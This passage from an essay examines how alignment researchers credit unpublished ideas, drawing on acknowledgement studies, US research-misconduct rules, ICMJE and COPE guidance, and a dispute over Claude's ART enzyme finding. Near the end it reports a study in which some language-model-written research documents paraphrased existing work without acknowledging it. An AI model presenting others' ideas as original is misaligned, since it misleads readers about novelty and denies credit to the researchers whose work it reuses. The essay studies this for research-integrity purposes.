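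The author in this example was careful but still failed to give full attribution, because nobody told them about the listener. A general remark that the book owes more to conversation than its notes can record would be honest, but it would not help readers trace where any idea came from. For at least the main arguments, an author could cite the earliest text they know of and say whether they had already heard the argument in conversation. This would take a sentence or two per argument, and readers who knew of an earlier source could then correct it.

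### What thanks reveal about access

Readers also use acknowledgements to work out whom an author knows. In a comment on the 2019 strategy post, Dai wrote that he had recently heard of a "fair bit" of private research and discussion about AI strategy and governance among people at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI, some of it in Google Docs. Judging by the post's acknowledgements, he thought its authors were not very "plugged in" to these discussions, and he added that he wasn't either. One author agreed, and described themselves as even less plugged in than their two colleagues.

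Dai's guess was correct, but this kind of inference can easily go wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of posts by insiders thank at least one well-known insider, while only 10 per cent of posts by outsiders do. Out of a hundred posts from each group, 20 by insiders and 90 by outsiders would thank no well-known insider. A reader who assumed that outsiders wrote all 110 would be wrong about 18 per cent of them. If insiders often asked authors not to name them, so that only half of the insiders' posts thanked one, the reader would be wrong about 36 per cent of the posts without such thanks. Requests for privacy therefore make acknowledgements a poorer guide to who is inside a network.

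If readers judge authors by the people they thank, authors have a reason to thank prominent people for very small favours, and an unknown author who thanks nobody famous may get less attention than the argument deserves. Itemised credit gives some protection against inflated thanks, because it is harder to invent a specific contribution than to add a name to a list, and the person named can object if the description is wrong.

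Dai thought being outside the private discussions had some advantages. He listed three options: joining them, pressing for a public forum that strategy researchers would use, or starting a separate public discussion. He favoured the last if there were enough people and no serious danger in publishing, because groups that work in different ways have different blind spots. He noted that Bitcoin and updateless decision theory both came out of informal online forums. Someone objected that public work on strategy would probably do harm, since good work would reveal dangerous information and bad work would confuse people. The same person thought it would probably be best to have partly independent teams in some contact with each other.

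Dai later gained access to a small sample of the private documents and found a possible blind spot. All the governance documents he saw seemed to assume that developers could make advanced AI both safe and competitive at a reasonable cost, so the main problem would be stopping companies from neglecting safety in a race. However, technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible amount of safety work would be enough, in which case countries might have to agree to limit or slow AI development. Someone else had the same impression of governance researchers who were not much involved in technical work, except Bostrom.

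Acknowledgements could help readers notice when a paper may not have had the technical review it needed. If a governance paper relies on a technical assumption and thanks only governance researchers, readers have some reason to ask whether anyone with technical knowledge checked it. This doesn't prove an oversight, because someone who was consulted may have preferred not to be named.

### What thanks record in finance

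Economists have studied informal help on a much larger scale. For *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics*, Rose and Georg (2021) collected 5,784 acknowledgement sections from papers published in six finance journals between 1997 and 2011. They recorded the people thanked for comments and the seminars and conferences where the work was presented. The sections contained 48,141 acknowledged comments, or about eight per section.

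Of the 14,787 researchers in the data, 56 per cent are thanked in the sampled papers but wrote none of them. Some presumably published in other journals or fields.

People who publish a lot are not always the ones who help most. Rose and Georg found a correlation of only about 0.5 between measures of a researcher's productivity and how often authors thanked them. In a smaller sample of 2,782 articles, Georg and Rose (2022) found that the economists most central in the network of thanks were not necessarily the most productive authors. This is consistent with Dai's observation that some people who comment on private alignment drafts almost never write in public.

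Rose and Georg built their networks by drawing a link from each author to each person the author thanked. If a paper has k authors, each link counts as 1/k. A commenter thanked in a single-author paper therefore gets one link worth 1, and a commenter thanked in a four-author paper gets four links worth a quarter each, so a long author list doesn't inflate the commenter's total.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* thanks Christiano and thirteen other people, and the same method would give each of them the same total, even though the paper also credits Christiano in a footnote with a particular distinction. Rose and Georg assume that anyone thanked without a stated role helped with the ideas. They have to assume something, but under this assumption a person who found a fatal error counts no more than a person who said the paper was interesting.

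Papers with comments from well-connected colleagues tended to have more academic impact. Rose and Georg don't claim that the comments caused this, and well-connected people may be more willing to read promising papers. Research on immunology provides somewhat better evidence of a causal effect. Rose and Georg cite Alexander Oettl's finding that the quality of researchers' output fell by 14 per cent when they lost "helpful" co-authors, meaning co-authors whom other people often thanked.

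They also found that, over three years, women received thanks in 0.4 fewer papers and from 0.6 fewer authors than comparable men. The cause could be that authors ask women for comments less often, or that they ask equally often but give credit less often. These explanations call for different remedies, but a count of thanks can't distinguish them because it omits unacknowledged help.

Authors may also thank people strategically, because a famous name might impress readers or influence an editor's choice of referees. Rose and Georg think several patterns in their data are evidence against this being common. They also removed each journal's current and recent managing editors from the lists, since nearly every paper thanks the editor. Reciprocal thanks were common, but they have an innocent explanation, because colleagues who read each other's drafts will naturally thank each other.

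Even the names need careful checking. Rose and Georg matched 18,949 versions of names to 14,787 people. Authors had thanked one journal editor, Campbell Harvey, under four spellings, one of them a typo. Matching names would be harder on alignment forums, because many contributors use pseudonyms, and an author may thank someone by a real name that readers can't connect with the person's posts.

The exact figures probably don't apply to alignment. Rose and Georg chose finance partly because informal help is more common in economics than in many natural sciences, and partly because people in a single subfield are likely to share customs for acknowledging help. Alignment researchers come from machine learning, philosophy and mathematics, and many publish on forums where no editor expects an acknowledgements section. The more general findings seem more likely to apply. In alignment too, author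 lists probably omit many people who helped, and a researcher's publications are probably a poor guide to how much they help others.

Rose and Georg's own acknowledgements are mostly blanket thanks. They thank the acting editor and two referees for comments that substantially improved the paper, then list ten other people without saying what any of them contributed. They name one person for research assistance and one for editorial assistance, but readers can't tell who, if anyone, suggested one of the analyses. They also say that the paper previously circulated as "Mirror, Mirror On The Wall, Who is the Most Central of Them ...", so anyone trying to date an idea in it can search for the earlier version. Noting earlier titles would be useful in alignment papers too.

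### What itemised credit costs

The most obvious drawback of describing each commenter's contribution is the time it takes. At three minutes each, describing eight contributions takes 24 minutes, but it could take hours if the author waits until publication and has to search through old comments. Hubinger and colleagues kept the work manageable by giving Christiano a footnote for one distinction and listing everyone else together. This is a sensible compromise if the footnotes cover the contributions that changed the argument, though the author has to decide which those are.

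Specific credit can also be wrong. "X suggested this argument" is false if Y suggested it, whereas a list of names is accurate as long as everyone on it helped. Christiano allowed for this by writing "I believe" before he credited Yudkowsky and Miles for corrigibility. Readers can also help by pointing out earlier work. In a LessWrong discussion, someone worried that strategic ability might be the last step towards an AI powerful enough to take over the world. Another person replied in two sentences, with a "Just fyi" and no accusation, that others had made similar points, and linked to a recent post by the user benwr.

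People may hesitate to accept thanks because readers could assume that they agree with the work. Institutions use a standard disclaimer to prevent the same assumption. For example, the Kiel Institute for the World Economy stated in Rose and Georg's working paper, which it issued, that the author and not the Institute is responsible for the contents. An author can write a similar sentence about commenters.

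Describing the disagreement is more informative. "Farah raised this objection and does not think my reply answers it" gives Farah credit and makes her position clear. With blanket thanks, readers can't tell which of the people listed were critics. An author should show a critic the sentence before publishing it, since a careless summary could misstate the critic's view.

The most serious risk in acknowledging private help is exposing someone who wanted to stay private. Dai handled this by referring to "a source" and describing the private documents in general terms, without saying who wrote them. One reader thanked him for making the most useful private information public while revealing little else. Dai also made clear that someone had told him about the private discussions, so he did not take credit for discovering them himself.

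One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum shared views on AI governance by publishing excerpts from their own emails, explaining that the excerpts came from a recent discussion and were out of order. This protects the other people in the discussion, who may not want anyone to know they took part, but it also hides any help they gave. If a correspondent's question led the writer to a new argument, readers won't see that question.

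A writer could acknowledge private help without naming anyone by saying that a correspondent prompted the argument. It would be even better to ask the correspondent first, and research institutions have formal rules about permission. If the correspondent declines to be named, the writer can keep the name in a private note and add it later if the correspondent agrees.

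## What research rules say about unpublished ideas

Universities, funders and journals have formal rules on credit, and some cover unpublished ideas. Most were written for biomedical research, and few bind someone who writes about alignment for a forum or a company. They are still useful because they cover questions that alignment writers otherwise settle by habit, such as when someone who helped should be listed as an author.

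### Why copyright does not help

Copyright protects the words in which someone expresses an idea, including the words of a private comment if they are original enough, but it doesn't protect the idea itself. The US Copyright Act expressly excludes ideas, concepts, principles and discoveries. If an author copies a colleague's three-paragraph comment into a paper without permission, the colleague may have a copyright claim. The colleague has no such claim if the author explains the same idea in new words.

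Copyright's exclusion of ideas lets people argue with each other. If copyright covered ideas, Yudkowsky might have been able to stop Dai from publishing a decision theory with the same central idea as his, and critics would need permission to explain an argument they wanted to refute. In the United States, these restrictions would normally last for the author's life plus 70 years.

Copyright is mainly about permission, while plagiarism is about attribution. Copying a whole essay may infringe copyright even if the copier names its writer. Passing off a 200-year-old essay as new is plagiarism, even though it doesn't infringe copyright.

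### The federal definition of plagiarism

US rules on research misconduct cover ideas. The federal regulation 42 CFR Part 93 defines plagiarism as appropriating "another person's ideas, processes, results, or words" without giving appropriate credit. It applies to research supported by the Public Health Service, a group of federal health agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Health and Human Services revised the regulation in 2024, and all the new requirements apply from 1 January 2026 (*Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*, 2024).

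The federal definition of plagiarism lists ideas separately from words, and it doesn't require the other person to have published the idea. Someone who takes an argument from a private draft could therefore commit plagiarism under this definition without copying a sentence.

However, the same section excludes "authorship or credit disputes", including those among former collaborators who jointly developed or carried out a research project. *Research misconduct* (2020), from an earlier edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, defined plagiarism in almost the same words but did not mention credit disputes. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees these cases for HHS, already left credit disputes out of its working definition. According to an archived copy of ORI's policy, many allegations of plagiarism involve former collaborators.

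Former collaborators can still treat each other badly, but ORI leaves such cases to others. One likely reason is that everyone on a joint project had access to its ideas, and several of them may sincerely remember the same idea as their own.

Under ORI's policy, plagiarism also includes the unauthorised use of ideas or unique methods from a "privileged communication", such as a grant or manuscript review. It is unclear whether a draft that a friend shares in a Google Doc would qualify. The friend may expect as much confidentiality as an author who submits to a journal, but that expectation is usually unwritten.

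### What a finding of misconduct requires

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, taking an idea without credit can lead to a finding of misconduct only if the act departs significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community and the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution or HHS must also show that misconduct more likely than not occurred.

The state-of-mind requirement would protect many people who misremember where an idea came from. A researcher who believes a colleague's idea was their own hasn't taken it knowingly. They might still have been reckless, for instance if they didn't check their own notes that named the colleague.

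The Code of Federal Regulations also defines "accepted practices" to include the professional norms of researchers and institutions that apply for and receive PHS awards. Commenters told HHS that this definition was too broad, but HHS kept it to allow for a growing range of disciplines. A researcher accused under the regulation therefore couldn't rely only on the customs of an online forum where people seldom credit comments.

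The regulation also gives people a reason to keep records. If an institution can prove that someone intentionally or knowingly destroyed records of the disputed research after learning of an allegation, the destruction is evidence of misconduct. Claiming to have the records but refusing to hand them over is also evidence of misconduct. In most alignment work, the owner of a draft can delete its comments at any time without formal consequence.

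Complaints have a time limit of six years, with exceptions. A complaint made in March 2026 about an idea taken for a 2019 paper would normally be too late, but it could go ahead if the author had reused the disputed part for their own benefit in a 2022 manuscript.

### Whom the federal rule binds

The regulation binds institutions that apply for or receive PHS support for biomedical or behavioural research. Much alignment work falls outside the regulation because AI companies, charitable funders or the researchers themselves pay for the work. A university must follow the regulation for its PHS-supported research, but this doesn't extend it to the university's privately funded alignment projects.

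The university may apply a similar rule anyway. Hinckley Allen, a law firm, reports that most institutions have adopted the federal definition of misconduct in their own policies, and the National Science Foundation uses the same basic definition of plagiarism for research it funds. The PHS regulation also lets institutions deal with conduct outside its definition, so a university could investigate a credit dispute that ORI would not take up.

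An independent researcher who posts on LessWrong may have no institution, in which case no research integrity office has a duty to investigate if somebody recognises their own idea in the post. That person can still write to the author, comment publicly or ask the forum's moderators to step in.

### Authorship and permission to name people

The best-known authorship rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* recommends that every author meet all four of these criteria:

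1. They made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for the whole work, including helping to resolve questions about its accuracy or integrity.

If Ana supplies the central idea of a paper and Ben never shows her the manuscript, she can't revise or approve it, and Ben could then use these criteria to claim that she doesn't qualify as an author. To prevent this, the ICMJE recommends that everyone who meets the first criterion have the chance to take part in drafting, review and final approval.

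People who helped but don't meet all four criteria for authorship belong in the acknowledgements. The ICMJE lets authors thank them individually or as a group, but asks authors to specify what they contributed. It also advises editors to require written permission from everyone acknowledged, because an acknowledgement may imply that the person endorses the work. The Council of Science Editors is less strict and asks authors to notify the people they name or get their permission.

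If people can't agree on who deserves to be an author, the ICMJE says the institution where they did the work should investigate, not the journal editor. This advice is hard to follow for a paper whose authors met online and have no institution.

Machine learning conferences are closer to alignment research. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) relied on a principle in its code of ethics that authors must acknowledge all contributions to the research. Taken literally, the principle would cover a useful comment on a private draft. By itself, it doesn't settle whether the commenter should be an author or be thanked in the acknowledgments.

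APA Style, the American Psychological Association's guide to writing and citation, has a format for crediting a private message. The author names the person in the text, adds the words "personal communication" and gives as exact a date as possible. The message doesn't go in the reference list. Because citation databases are built from reference lists, an idea that ten papers credit to someone's emails may add nothing to that person's citation count.

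### Reviewers who read work in confidence

Journals give unpublished ideas their clearest protection during peer review. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* treats a submitted manuscript as the authors' private, confidential property. Reviewers must not appropriate its ideas before publication, discuss it publicly or keep a copy for themselves.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises editors and publishers, gives similar advice. Its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) tells reviewers not to use what they learn for their own or anyone else's advantage, and to decline a manuscript that is very similar to one they are preparing. COPE expects a similar ethical framework for reviews of preprints and conference submissions, so the advice is also relevant to alignment research.

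If an author suspects a reviewer of taking an idea, the editor can follow COPE's flowchart *Reviewer suspected to have appropriated an author's ideas or data* (2021). It allows the editor to handle the case as plagiarism if the reviewer has published a paper.

Some reviewers admit to breaking these rules. In a survey reported by the Peer Review Congress, 26 of 1,414 reviewers (2 per cent) said they had used information from a manuscript for personal or academic benefit before its publication. Some had changed their research plans, some had hurried to submit their own work on the subject, and some had copied part of the manuscript. In answer to another question, 153 of 1,413 said they had shown manuscripts to colleagues without asking. The true figures may well be higher, since reviewers have reasons not to admit such things and may forget where they learned something.

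Peer review rules are mainly designed to stop reviewers from taking authors' ideas, and they offer much less to a reviewer who gives an author an idea. COPE wants journals to record the names of people who help with a review so that they can be recognized, but these records are private, so readers can't use them to find out who suggested an argument.

### One comment in three versions

Suppose Jonas is writing a paper about using AI to check code for errors. He shares a draft with Keiko, who has no other part in the project, and she leaves a comment that he uses. How much credit he owes her depends on what she wrote.

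Jonas's draft says that if two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, 2 per cent of errors will get past both. Keiko points out that the figure is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Jonas corrects it, which doesn't change his claim that a second checker helps.

Jonas claims that adding a second checker always reduces the number of missed errors. Keiko gives a counterexample: two copies of the same model could miss exactly the same errors, so 10 per cent would still get through. Jonas now claims only that a second checker helps if it makes different mistakes.

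Jonas's draft describes a single checker but no way to deal with the errors that checker misses. Keiko suggests adding a second checker trained on different data. Jonas drops most of the draft and writes a paper with her suggestion as its central idea.

| Rule | Correction | Counterexample | Central idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | No credit required if Jonas uses his own words | The same | The same |
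| Code of Federal Regulations, if it applies | Leaving Keiko out is very unlikely to be misconduct | Her idea needs appropriate credit, but a complaint might count as an excluded credit dispute | The same, with a stronger case for credit |
| ICMJE | Acknowledge her help, with permission | Offer her the chance to qualify as an author if the contribution was substantial, otherwise acknowledge it | Offer her the chance to qualify as an author |
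| APA Style | A citation is unnecessary for a corrected sum | Cite her comment as a personal communication if the text relies on it | The same, though a citation doesn't settle authorship |
| COPE guidance for reviewers | Doesn't cover a comment on a friend's private draft | The same | The same |

The counterexample is the hardest case under the ICMJE criteria. Keiko changed the paper's main claim, which sounds like a substantial contribution, but she did it in two sentences. The criteria were also written for medical studies, and a conceptual paper may have no data to analyse or interpret. Jonas could reasonably treat the counterexample as part of the paper's conception and invite her to join the paper, or treat it as very good criticism and credit her by name. He should at least tell her which he plans to do while he can still change the plan.

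When Keiko supplies the central idea, Jonas should invite her to help write and approve the paper. She might refuse because she has no time or doesn't want to be accountable for the rest of the work. He would then acknowledge the idea as hers, with her permission.

Under the federal exclusion, someone who contributed one idea to one draft might have a better chance of a plagiarism finding than someone who worked on the project for a year. The more Keiko contributes, the more she looks like a joint developer of the project, and the easier it becomes to describe her complaint as a credit dispute between collaborators. A year-long collaborator would have a stronger claim to authorship, but would have to pursue it through the institution or with the other authors.

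The rules also depend on how Keiko came to read the draft. If a journal had sent it to her for review, she could not use Jonas's ideas before he published them. When Jonas sends it to her himself, no reviewer rule applies, although the federal definition might if it covers the project. Jonas can reduce the uncertainty by writing at the top of the draft whether readers may use or discuss its ideas.

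None of these rules fully covers what to do if Keiko doesn't want her name in the paper. The ICMJE wants authors to acknowledge contributors and to get their permission, but its guidance on acknowledgements doesn't cover how to credit a contributor who refuses. Jonas could credit the counterexample to an anonymous reader.

### Ideas told to an AI system

Researchers now also share unpublished ideas with AI systems, often while asking for help with code or a draft. If the company that runs the system trains later models on these conversations, an idea could conceivably reach another user without the name of the person who had it. The company's employees might also read the conversations, if its terms allow it. These are only possibilities, and users usually have no way to check whether either has happened in a particular case.

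A dispute in September 2026 raised this question in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual system, named ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and in ART its gene lies next to a repeating pattern of DNA. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes and found the promising candidate after about 21 hours. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

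Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing their work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he told CNN it was "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude regularly for three years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had used these drafts to train later models.

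Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the ART system. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic saw Claude's key contribution as identifying an array of RNA molecules and a protein associated with the enzyme. Mestre said his group had found these more than a year earlier.

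Much of what the two sides say is compatible. Mestre's group may have had the finding first, and Anthropic may have stated it publicly first. The two sides disagree about whether Claude could have learned anything from Mestre, and there is no public evidence that it did. Anthropic's denial is specific, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer and outsiders can't inspect its training data.

Independent discovery is plausible because both groups could search public data, and two groups that study the same data may well notice the same pattern. The Insider reports Mestre's claim that his group analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. Mestre could answer that training on his drafts would have led a model to the data. The shared data therefore don't show which explanation is right.

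Dated copies of Mestre's conversations with Claude could show what he knew and when he shared it, but not that a later model learned from them. Someone would need to examine Anthropic's training records to establish that. The agents' full instructions and logs would also help, because they could show whether anything led the agents towards this enzyme. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists had not described their precise prompts.

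Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme underlying the finding. Nobody has shown what the system does or that it can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary.

Mathematicians have raised similar worries about OpenAI. After the company claimed to have solved a long-standing problem, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using its AI to work towards a solution. The same could happen to alignment researchers who develop ideas with a chatbot, and they would have as little access to the company's records as he did.

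The existing rules don't fit well when an AI model repeats an idea it absorbed in training. The federal definition of research misconduct concerns people who act intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and in this case perhaps nobody involved would know whose idea it was. The ICMJE forbids reviewers to upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality, but a friend who reads a private draft hasn't promised to avoid this unless the author asked. An author who doesn't want a draft uploaded to such a system should tell readers before sharing it.

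### Unattributed sources and disclosure

An AI system can also pass on published ideas without naming their source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to check 50 research documents written by language models for similarities to existing work. Earlier studies had instead asked experts to judge how novel and feasible ideas from language models were.

The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent) either paraphrased existing work, matching its method step by step, or borrowed significantly from it. The documents did not acknowledge the originals, and built-in plagiarism detectors missed the borrowing. The sample is small, so even if the 50 were a random selection from a larger set, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse. A close match doesn't prove that the model learned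 the idea from that particular paper, but a human author who submitted the document would still be presenting existing work as new.

The experts could make these comparisons because they could find the earlier work. If a document had repeated an idea from a private draft, the experts would probably have counted it as original. The study therefore doesn't measure how often AI systems repeat unpublished ideas.

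In January 2026, the ICMJE added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). It warns that AI tools may use sources without proper attribution, and it makes human authors responsible for citing those sources and avoiding plagiarism. It also bars authors from listing an AI system as an author, because the system can't be accountable for the work, and from citing AI-generated material as a primary source.

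Authors also have to disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose. They report help with writing in the acknowledgements and use the methods section to describe any use in collecting data, analysing it or making figures. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. ICLR also told authors to disclose any use of a large language model for its 2026 conference.

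Disclosing AI use doesn't replace crediting people. Suppose Jonas pastes Keiko's counterexample into a chatbot and asks for a clearer paragraph. He could truthfully report that he used the chatbot for editing, but readers still wouldn't know the counterexample was Keiko's. He has to credit her separately, and he can't rely on the chatbot to do it, since he may never have given it her name.
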